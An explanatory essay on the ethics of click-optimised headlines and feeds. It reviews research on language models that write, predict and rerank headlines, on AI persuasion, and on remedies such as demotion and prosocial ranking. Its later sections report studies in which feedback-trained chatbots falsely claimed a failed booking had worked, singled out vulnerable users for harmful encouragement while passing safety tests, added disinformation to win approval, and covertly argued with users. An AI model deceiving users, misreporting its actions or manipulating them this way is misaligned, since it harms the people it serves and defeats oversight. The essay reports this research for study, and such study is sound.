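The software's lack of human-like intent doesn't excuse the people who built it. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for making a system safe even when it behaves unpredictably. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests asking whether the harm was foreseeable, a standard from negligence law. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone who aims to get what they want from other people, and is reckless about how, can be manipulating them. Her description fits a newsroom that pursues clicks without ever asking why its headlines get them.

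Several people share responsibility for a headline test. Writers are responsible for the versions they enter, because the software can only choose among those, and editors are responsible for what they let through. If a newsroom lets the system publish winners automatically, the person who set it up that way has given up a final check and should answer for that decision. The company that supplies the tool chooses the measure of success.

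Publishers are also more to blame for a misleading headline if they know that it misleads. An editor who runs "Lead found in city schools' water" without noticing that it could suggest every school is affected has been careless at most. If parents then write in to say they read it that way, and the editor still makes such wording a house rule because it won the headline test, the editor is misleading people knowingly, even though software found the technique.

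### Four defences of optimised headlines

Editors can fairly say that every headline emphasises something. Even the plain headline leaves out that the three schools are all on the East Side. Defenders of "nudges", or subtle changes to how choices are presented, similarly argue that choices have to be presented in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

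The reply works against an editor who chooses an emphasis because it misleads people, but not against emphasis itself. A headline test falls somewhere in between, because a newsroom that publishes whatever wins knows which headline attracts more readers but never checks whether it misleads them.

Readers also know that headlines compete for their attention. By the standard that Susser and colleagues apply to cigarette packets, this is a good defence of an ordinary test, since people understand roughly why headlines are catchy. Secrecy and personalisation weaken this defence. Readers of a printed newspaper could safely assume that their neighbours had the same front page, and a personalised site can take advantage of that assumption when it is no longer true. Some readers also know less than others about how headlines work. In Vijaykumar's experiment, people who knew less about news media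 were more likely to find clickbait credible.

Strong feelings can be the right response to the facts, and few people would call a graphic film about texting while driving manipulative just because it frightens drivers. Parents with a child at one of the three schools have good reason to be alarmed, and those who don't yet know which schools failed have reason to check. A headline that worries all the parents until they check the list therefore seems fair. But a writer who leaves the schools' names out of the story, so that parents stay worried and keep coming back, is exploiting them.

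Readers are free to leave, which shows that publishers don't coerce them, but manipulated people also make their own choices. According to the philosopher Massimo Renzo, manipulation relies on people's capacity to respond to reasons, which the manipulator uses for other purposes. Readers also can't judge whether the fact a headline withholds is worth a click until they have clicked, and some people find it much harder to leave than others. If an anxious parent opens every frightening story, a feed that ranks posts separately for each user can learn to show that parent more of them, even without any record of the anxiety.

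A headline that wastes 20 seconds for each of 150,000 people wastes about 833 hours in total, even if, as defenders might add, each wasted click does almost no harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about one person, who may lose only the chance to do the laundry in a single session but suffers a serious loss over years of scrolling. Scale increases the harm a headline does, but it can't make an honest headline manipulative.

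### Manipulation without harm, and harm without manipulation

Some philosophers would say that manipulation always does at least one kind of harm. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy, meaning their ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that an autonomous person wouldn't want to do without every form of manipulation, since courtship, for example, often involves some.

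Whichever view of autonomy is right, optimised headlines can do at least four other kinds of harm. They can leave people with false beliefs, take up time they later regret spending, make them more hostile to another group, or hurt those who are especially vulnerable. Any of these harms can occur without manipulation, and vice versa.

Suppose an editor withholds the inspectors' results purely to get clicks. A parent opens the story, finds their child's school on the list and tells the child to stop drinking the water. The editor acted manipulatively on Klenk's account, but the parent is much better off. Sunstein adds that manipulation can be fun when someone does it "with a smile and a wink". Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argues that because people can't avoid being manipulated, well-intentioned people should be more willing to manipulate them for good ends. The usual objection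 is that outsiders know less about people's interests than those people do themselves, and it is especially strong against a publisher that knows only what its readers clicked.

Suppose an editor chooses the plain headline to inform parents. Strangers read it and send threats to the principals of the three schools. A parent with severe anxiety can't sleep for a week, although their child's school passed. Nobody has manipulated anyone, yet the story has led to harm. The editor may still have been right to publish it, because other parents needed to know about the lead.

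Whether a headline harms a reader depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. A parent who reads "Toxic lead contaminates water at three city schools" is probably better off than if the newspaper had ignored the story, but may be worse off than if they had read the plain headline. The second comparison matters for a headline test, because the newsroom had already decided to run the story and was only choosing the wording.

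The publisher could make that comparison by surveying the readers of each version, but would need to look at vulnerable readers separately. If a headline leaves 95 readers in 100 slightly better informed and the other five lose a night's sleep over it, the average may still look like an improvement.

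## What changes when language models write and test the messages?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the competing versions of a headline, and other models can predict which ones readers will click. Put together, they form a loop:

1. A language model writes many headlines for a story.
2. A predictor, trained on earlier tests, scores them and keeps the best few.
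3. Readers see those few in an ordinary headline test.
4. Their clicks train the predictor and the writer for the next story.

The fourth step is the biggest change, because lessons carry over to the next story without an editor turning them into house rules, even if nobody could state them.

### The cost of 25 headlines

An editor who spends a minute on each headline needs 25 minutes to write 25, while a language model can write them in seconds. Screening them is just as fast. Jung and An trained one version of their model on Upworthy's click data in 78 minutes on a single Apple computer. It then scored 4,407 sets of rival headlines in about eight minutes, a rate at which 25 headlines take less than a second.

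Testing a headline still takes as many readers as it did before language models. If a typical Upworthy test had compared 25 headlines instead of four, each would have had only about 570 impressions, and the smallest lift the test could reliably detect would have risen from about 54% to about 135%. If all 25 were equally good, the top scorer would, by chance, look about two thirds better than it really was.

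Language models make it easy to write many headlines, which makes the software that predicts their success more important. A publisher that can't test 25 headlines on readers has to use this software to discard about 20 of them first, so any bias in its predictions affects which headlines readers can choose from.

### Can a model pick the winner?

People are bad at predicting which headline will get more clicks. In *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), people saw pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click-through rates and picked the one with the higher rate no more often than chance. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, did little better when asked to pick the winner from all the headlines in a test, and was right 38% to 40% of the time. Showing it solved examples with wrong answers helped about as much as showing it examples with right ones.

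Two models trained on Upworthy's results did better, at 46% to 47%. One was a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on headline tests. The other used embedding regression, which predicts a headline's click-through rate from a numerical representation of its meaning (an embedding). Ye and colleagues put random guessing at 33%, although the mix of test sizes in their data implies about 25%.

In August 2026, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues repeated the contest with a much smaller language model (*Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*). It had 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 8 billion in the earlier study. They fine-tuned it to name the winner from a list. It was right in 35.7% of 3,263 tests, probably the same ones Ye and colleagues used, while embedding regression was right in 42.8%. In about 2% of tests, the language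 model named an option that wasn't on the list. It also overrated clickbait such as "You won't believe this...", although readers often preferred something clearer. The researchers suspect that its earlier training on web text had biased it towards sensational wording.

They concluded that embedding regression suits the task better than a small language model. *Grounding*, a November 2026 paper by Jung and An, suggests that the training method matters more than the model's size. Jung and An trained models on Upworthy tests from before October 2014 and tried them on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests.

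| Method | Picked the headline with more clicks |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model, asked which did better | 72.1% |
| Embedding classifier, trained on test results | About 75% |
| 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

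Here the small language model easily beats the embedding method. One likely reason is that it learned from the number of clicks each headline received, which gives more information than knowing only which headline won. The two papers also used different embedding methods and different measures, so the comparison isn't exact.

The percentages in the table make every method look more accurate than it is, because Jung and An used only the most clearly separated pair from each test. About a third of the later tests had no such pair. When their best model had to choose among all the headlines in a test, it picked the winner 47% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. That is accurate enough to screen out weak headlines, but not to replace the test.

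Asking a model to judge headlines and training it to do so can give different results, much as people's stated preferences can differ from their actual choices. Upworthy headlines with a question mark tended to lose to rivals without one. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model favoured the question headlines, and Opus's judgements reflected less than half of readers' dislike of them. A newsroom that screened headlines by asking a chatbot could end up with more question headlines than its readers want.

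Information about individual readers can matter more than training. On Microsoft's news site, Jung and An's trained model correctly guessed which of several articles a person had clicked 29% of the time from the headlines alone, compared with 22% by chance. When the model was also given up to ten headlines the person had clicked before, its accuracy rose to 38%. An ordinary commercial model given the same history did about as well without any training on clicks. But text predicted little about how long people watched short videos.

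Predictions can also serve as starting data for a test. In LOLA, a headline with a predicted click-through rate of 1% might begin the test as if it had already received 10 clicks from 1,000 impressions. A bandit algorithm then divides the traffic between headlines, and real clicks gradually outweigh the assumed ones. In simulations on Upworthy's old results, LOLA brought in 8% to 9% more clicks than a standard A/B test when there was little traffic, and 4% to 5% more when there was plenty.

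### How much of the loop is already running?

The best-documented real example is in advertising. Since November 2023, Meta has offered Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the model behind it on clicks.

They started with old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image and target audience. From these they made pairs, marked which text had the higher click-through rate, and trained a scoring model to tell the better text from the worse. The writing model then produced new texts, and training adjusted it to maximise

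score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and β and α set how heavily drift and length count against a text. The drift penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. The formula does not measure whether the text is true.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this click-trained model or one that only imitated well-written advertisements. The click-trained model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations with it, which suggests that they liked it too. Because the experiment counted only clicks, impressions and advertisements, it can't show whether the more successful texts were less accurate.

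Advertisers still chose which texts to run, and the model learned from only one batch of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own advertisements back into training so that it could discover new styles.

Some news publishers already test AI-written headlines. The evidence for screening headlines with a click predictor comes from Upworthy's old tests. Jung and An suggest that a predictor like theirs could be used to train a language model to write headlines, as Meta's scoring model was used to train its writing model, but they say this is untested. It is unclear whether any newsroom trains a headline-writing model on its own readers' clicks.

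### What training for approval does to the words

If a language model is trained on audience reactions, its messages may become less honest. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulations of sales, elections and social media. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, were told to stay truthful as they wrote pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model played these people, using a short biography for each.

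The researchers then trained each writer on the winning versions. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. On new items, the trained models beat the originals in 50.5% to 57.5% of choices. Another model compared the messages with the source material and flagged problems.

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
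| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading product claims | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Some of the falsehoods were small. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, and a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

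Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so winning approval doesn't require inventing facts. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income, populism and misleading product claims rose again, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

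Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That supports the simulated gain in sales, but it doesn't show that real markets reward deception. A real customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, whereas the simulated customers never found out. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims, which would reduce the problem.

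In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a different danger: a model can learn to treat some people worse than others. They trained a chatbot over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that such behaviour was fine.

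The researchers then changed those therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they had written, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else. Averages across all users would hardly reveal this behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop it, but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

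Williams and colleagues designed the simulated vulnerable users to reward harmful answers and gave them backgrounds that hinted at gullibility. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such people through training, but not how common they are or how easily a system could spot them in real life. A headline shown to every reader can't single them out, but a personalised site could if their past clicks identified them as clearly as the simulated users' messages did.

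### From headlines to conversations

A chatbot can make a longer case than a headline of about 15 words, and in conversation AI now persuades people better than experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the humans did.

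AI also beat professional canvassers at raising real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by about 21p.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which were false.

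These results give little reason to expect AI to write unusually persuasive single headlines, because 15 words leave no room for that advantage. Its main strength in headline writing is the number of versions it can produce. The effect of conversations with AI on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

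Participants in those conversations could see that someone was arguing with them. Many people worry more about influence they don't notice, which Susser and colleagues treat as the mark of manipulation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared hidden and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, paid 3,160 US voters to use it for everyday tasks, and after four weeks randomly assigned them to groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income over the next eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

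The single open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just distinguishable from zero and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median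 of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Measuring the open conversation's effect immediately probably widened the gap. But even among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the last day, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

To stay hidden, the chatbot had to wait for a suitable subject and keep its argument brief, which weakened its influence. Some users noticed anyway. They rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch.

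Velez and colleagues may have increased the effect by choosing an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and by paying people to use the chatbot often. They may also have reduced it by deliberately keeping their instructions restrained and by not training the model to persuade. An effect of 1 point could still matter in a close election.

They also tested only one kind of hidden influence, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations that users start. A feed can influence users without waiting for them to raise a topic, because it selects what they see. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed shifted several political opinions by about 5 to 7 points, without anyone arguing with the users directly. The two studies addressed different questions, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but covertly selecting what people see may well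 influence them more than slipping arguments into their conversations.

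## Which changes to headlines and feeds reduce the harm?

Newsrooms can apply the earliest safeguard, because they decide which headlines to test and what counts as winning. Later safeguards depend on platforms, which choose what to show, and on readers.

### Tests that count more than clicks

Suppose the plain school-water headline gets 150 clicks from 10,000 impressions, and 60% of those readers stay for at least 15 seconds. The withholding headline gets 180 clicks, but only 40% of its readers stay that long. The withholding headline would win an ordinary test, which counts all clicks, but the plain one would win by 90 to 72 if the test counted only readers who stay.

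Chartbeat's software already takes reading time into account, which penalises headlines that disappoint readers but does less to discourage those that frighten them. Ignoring some clicks also makes tests slower. If only half the clicks count, detecting a 10% lift at Upworthy's average click-through rate takes about 212,000 impressions per headline instead of 105,000. Return visits and cancellations are better evidence of whether readers were satisfied, but they come too late for a test that ends within hours.

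A survey of what readers believe could be much smaller. A publisher worried about the headline "Lead found in city schools' water" could show it and a plainer version to separate random samples of readers, then ask how many of the 40 schools had failed. If 20% of those who saw the original thought most schools had failed, compared with 10% for the plainer version, about 200 answers per version would reliably detect the difference. That is enough because a gap of 10 percentage points is far larger than the usual gap between two click-through rates. The survey would also reach people who scroll past the story. But people who answer may read more carefully than those who don't, so it would probably understate the confusion.

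Publishers can also ask readers what kind of writing they want. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a news app that let people adjust features such as an article's complexity or how much opinion it contained, without changing the event it covered. In large field experiments, people using the app read articles closer to their stated preferences and were more satisfied with their news. Most wanted less opinion and more fact, and this preference lasted, which suggests that people's reading habits partly reflect what publishers offer. A sizeable minority asked for news that matched their politics, and giving it to them may do nothing to reduce hostility.

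### Checking a headline before readers see it

An accuracy check protects people who never click, which a better measure of clicks can't do. Many editors already veto false headlines, but a literally true headline can also mislead, as did the one saying that researchers had eliminated HIV from living animals. The checker therefore has to read the article and ask whether it supports what someone would conclude from the headline alone.

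A language model could do this for 25 versions in seconds, but the wording may sway the model too. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether changing only the framing of a headline about the same event changes how misleading models judge it to be. Its researchers coded 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets by how intense their framing was. The two most intense levels, which covered suspense, threats and several kinds of manipulation at once, accounted for 25.2% of health headlines but 7.3% of finance headlines. If intense framing misleads a model, its mistakes would be most common in health news, where a false belief can be especially dangerous.

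The check costs some of an editor's time, and it costs clicks only when the vetoed version would have won.

### Rewriting headlines with AI

Instead of rejecting a headline, software can try to make it appealing without making it clickbait. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, argue that the two differ in degree. A headline can hold back a detail but keep the main fact, for example, or it can hold back the main fact. Their system steers a language model as it writes, one word or part of a word at a time. It scores each candidate for the next word as

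log(probability) + λ₁ × appeal − λ₂ × clickbait

The probability comes from the language model. Two smaller models estimate how strongly the headline so far uses the desired techniques ("appeal") and how likely it is to be clickbait. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each estimate counts.

Suppose the language model assigns equal probability to "shocking" and "high" as the next word. "Shocking" scores 0.8 for appeal and 0.9 for clickbait, while "high" scores 0.6 and 0.2. With the paper's weights of λ₁ = 0.5 for appeal and λ₂ = 1 for clickbait, "shocking" gains 0.1 for appeal and loses 0.7 for clickbait, relative to "high". Its odds fall from even to e^(−0.6), or about 0.55 to 1, so the system would pick it about 35% of the time.

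Aperstein and colleagues trained the smaller models on real Reuters headlines and on clickbait versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The clickbait model told the two apart almost perfectly, as they expected with such artificial data. They did not test the rewritten headlines on readers, so it is unknown whether the system raises clicks.

Their own examples also cast doubt on the claim that the rewrites stay faithful to the story. A report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million contract became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which implies a burden on taxpayers that the original didn't mention. A story about Arctic drilling in a tax bill became "Frozen ambitions stall in Washington's fiscal freeze", which no longer mentions drilling. Both rewrites had gone through the clickbait penalty. Because the penalty works on style, it would probably also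 let through "Lead found in city schools' water", which is misleading but sounds sober.

There is better evidence for making headlines less divisive. *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på* ("The news we click on most easily"; Trattner, 2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 articles from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Headlines about politics, society and war were more often negative and confrontational than those about lifestyle and entertainment. The researchers then used AI to rewrite headlines, and people found the new versions less polarising without losing interest in them. If that holds on a live site, a newsroom could use calmer wording and lose few readers. But people may find a headline less polarising and still feel just as hostile after reading it.

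Mild edits to headlines may not help. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which conservatives read liberal headlines revised by language models. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no effect, but deeper reframing made conservatives rate the news as more trustworthy and more complete. The models also overestimated how well their revisions worked, so their assessments can't replace testing with readers.

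Deeper rewrites pose a greater risk to accuracy. *Can AI Debias the News?* reports that 24.0% of people who compared the versions thought the synonyms had added, removed or changed a factual claim, and 38.1% thought the reframing had. The gain in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for these perceived changes. An editor would still have to check every rewrite, which would use up some of the time AI saves. The experiments used only ten opinion headlines from one outlet, MSNBC, so the results may differ for straight news.

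Calmer wording might also reduce subscriptions. Jeng, Kasangu and Starke found that people were more willing to pay for a news service when its headlines and images were negative. By contrast, Yan and Miller found that non-subscribers who read more polarising articles during an election became less likely to subscribe. The two studies measured different things, because a negative story doesn't necessarily set one group against another, and people who say they would pay for news don't always do so.

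### Demoting clickbait

Platforms can reduce the reward for clickbait by showing it to fewer people. In 2014 Facebook said one way to detect it was to measure how long people stayed on an article before returning to Facebook. It later treated withholding information and exaggerating in headlines as separate faults, and began demoting "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes, shares or comments.

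Upworthy lost three quarters of its audience in the year after Facebook's first announcement, which suggests that demotion can shrink a publisher's audience. The loss is weak evidence that readers were better off, because other publishers' clickbait may have replaced Upworthy's posts in their feeds.

*X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced in July 2026 that users who solicit engagement three or more times will lose their share of advertising revenue, and that X will consider suspending them. Bier's example was "I'll follow everyone who replies". He also said that Grok had become better at catching such posts, but X's own assurance doesn't show whether the rule has reduced them. A rule against soliciting replies also wouldn't cover a post that attacks West Siders and draws hundreds of furious replies without asking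 for them.

Detection errors can seriously harm honest publishers. Suppose 2% of posts are clickbait, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 posts, a platform using it would demote 180 clickbait posts and 490 honest ones, so about 73% of the demoted posts would be honest. The platform can flag fewer honest posts by raising the detector's threshold, but it will then miss more clickbait.

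A platform may also break its own rules. Google's guidelines for Discover, its personalised news feed, reject clickbait. Yet The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* reports that Google tested a feature there that replaced publishers' headlines with shorter ones, often more provocative and sometimes wrong. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect a games-console price for Valve's Steam Machine, but Google's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed". Even if a newsroom carefully tests and checks its headlines, its readers may see different ones.

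To find out whether demotion helps, a platform would need to switch it off for a random group of users and compare that group with other users on what they see, how long they read and how satisfied they are. Platforms routinely run such experiments, but outsiders rarely see the results.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

Researchers can test changes to feeds without a platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such experiment. The researchers recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and had them install a browser extension. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them.

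The analysis covers 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed it: those who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The researchers randomly assigned 2,729 of them to the platforms' usual ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition judged by experts, and the researchers chose the other two. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election.

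| Algorithm | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | Lower by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied a stereotype | Lower, but not significantly |
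| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, but not significantly |
| Add News | Added news on the user's usual topics from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | Lower by 0.044 standard deviations |

For all five together, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with the usual one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year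 in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception among the five and significantly reduced time on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. The increase on X matters for the business argument because it means at least one platform's usual ranking was not getting as much of its users' time as it could.

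People spent more time on X with the new feeds, but their reports of good experiences fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, so the extra time doesn't show that they liked the feeds. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the fall. Seeing more news can be depressing, and the algorithms may have removed posts that people valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed looks more promising because it reduced polarization by about as much as Add News without making people's experiences significantly worse. But the experiment was too small to show that any one of the five feeds was better than the others.

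The altered feeds had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even though one of them, Add News, was meant to inform people. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The small effect on polarization would be fairly weak evidence on its own. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three, and the polarization result was significant only at the 5% level. If the algorithms had done nothing and the outcomes were independent, testing ten outcomes at that level would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Similar results elsewhere make the effect more believable. An experiment in which people subscribed to news from the other side on Facebook narrowed the same gap by 0.96 points, and one that re-ranked posts on X narrowed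 it by 2.1 points.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. They couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users would probably share fewer polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts reached more people. These predictions are reasonable, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test them.

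### Moving hostile posts and rewarding accurate ones

The 2.1-point result comes from Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They built an AI classifier to find eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude and partisan animosity in posts, and it agreed with trained people about as often as they agreed with one another. A browser extension used a language model to reorder people's X feeds in real time, according to Scientific American.

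Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that people in the experiment became colder towards the other side when the feed amplified hostile political posts, and warmer when it demoted those posts. The experiment lasted only ten days, so it can't show whether people would get used to the change, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months and still found an effect.

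A feed could also promote posts that help people get the facts right. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* beliefs describes a 2026 experiment led by the psychologist Jason Burton. First, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

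- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides ("bridging")
- by how much the posts were expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

A feed of posts approved by the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated it as more insightful. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics. The last method made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based selection did.

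Readers' ratings can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy. A platform that replaced clicks with the question "Was this insightful?" might promote the same one-sided posts. An experiment with three posts and an immediate second answer is also very different from months of scrolling. And a platform can rank by accuracy only where it has some way to establish the truth.

Feeds that don't rank purely by engagement can still satisfy people. Ranking by stated preferences made Twitter users' feeds less hostile, and Bluesky users enjoyed a diversified feed at least as much as an engagement-based one. *Hat-trick at UMAP 2026* (2026), a research group's announcement, reports that when the Dutch news site NU.nl tried a more varied list of stories, click-through rates rose and readers found the stories more relevant.

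Much of this re-ranking relies on language models, so the instructions given to the model matter. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found that simple prompts for ranking news could amplify extreme content, and that adding constraints to the prompts could change that. They regard writing the prompt as a choice about values. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm designed to change attitudes raises serious ethical questions. A platform that secretly used one would be close to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, even if it aimed to make people less hostile. Announcing the change and letting people switch it off would largely answer that objection.

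### Preparing readers

Accuracy prompts can also help readers resist misleading headlines. They ask people to consider whether a headline is true, often by having them rate an unrelated one, before they decide what to share. In 2022, psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that such prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group. In research by Bell and colleagues, attention to accuracy also removed the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it repeated.

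Media literacy training teaches people how to judge sources and headlines. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%, and some of the improvement remained several weeks later. Well-educated Indians improved by 17.5%, but the gain had disappeared by a follow-up survey, and people in a mostly rural part of northern India did not improve at all.

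Inoculation warns people about a manipulation technique and shows them a weak example, so that they recognise it later. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false either-or choices, and ran two as advertisements on YouTube in 2022. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the technique than people who had not seen the video. Recognising a technique in a quiz within a day is easier than resisting it in a busy feed long afterwards.

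All three methods are better suited to false claims than to optimised headlines. A parent who stops to ask whether "Lead found in city schools' water" is true will correctly decide that it is. It would be more useful to ask what the headline leaves out. Training can also make people too suspicious. In the study by Guess and colleagues, the tips reduced belief in mainstream headlines as well, though by less than they reduced belief in false ones.

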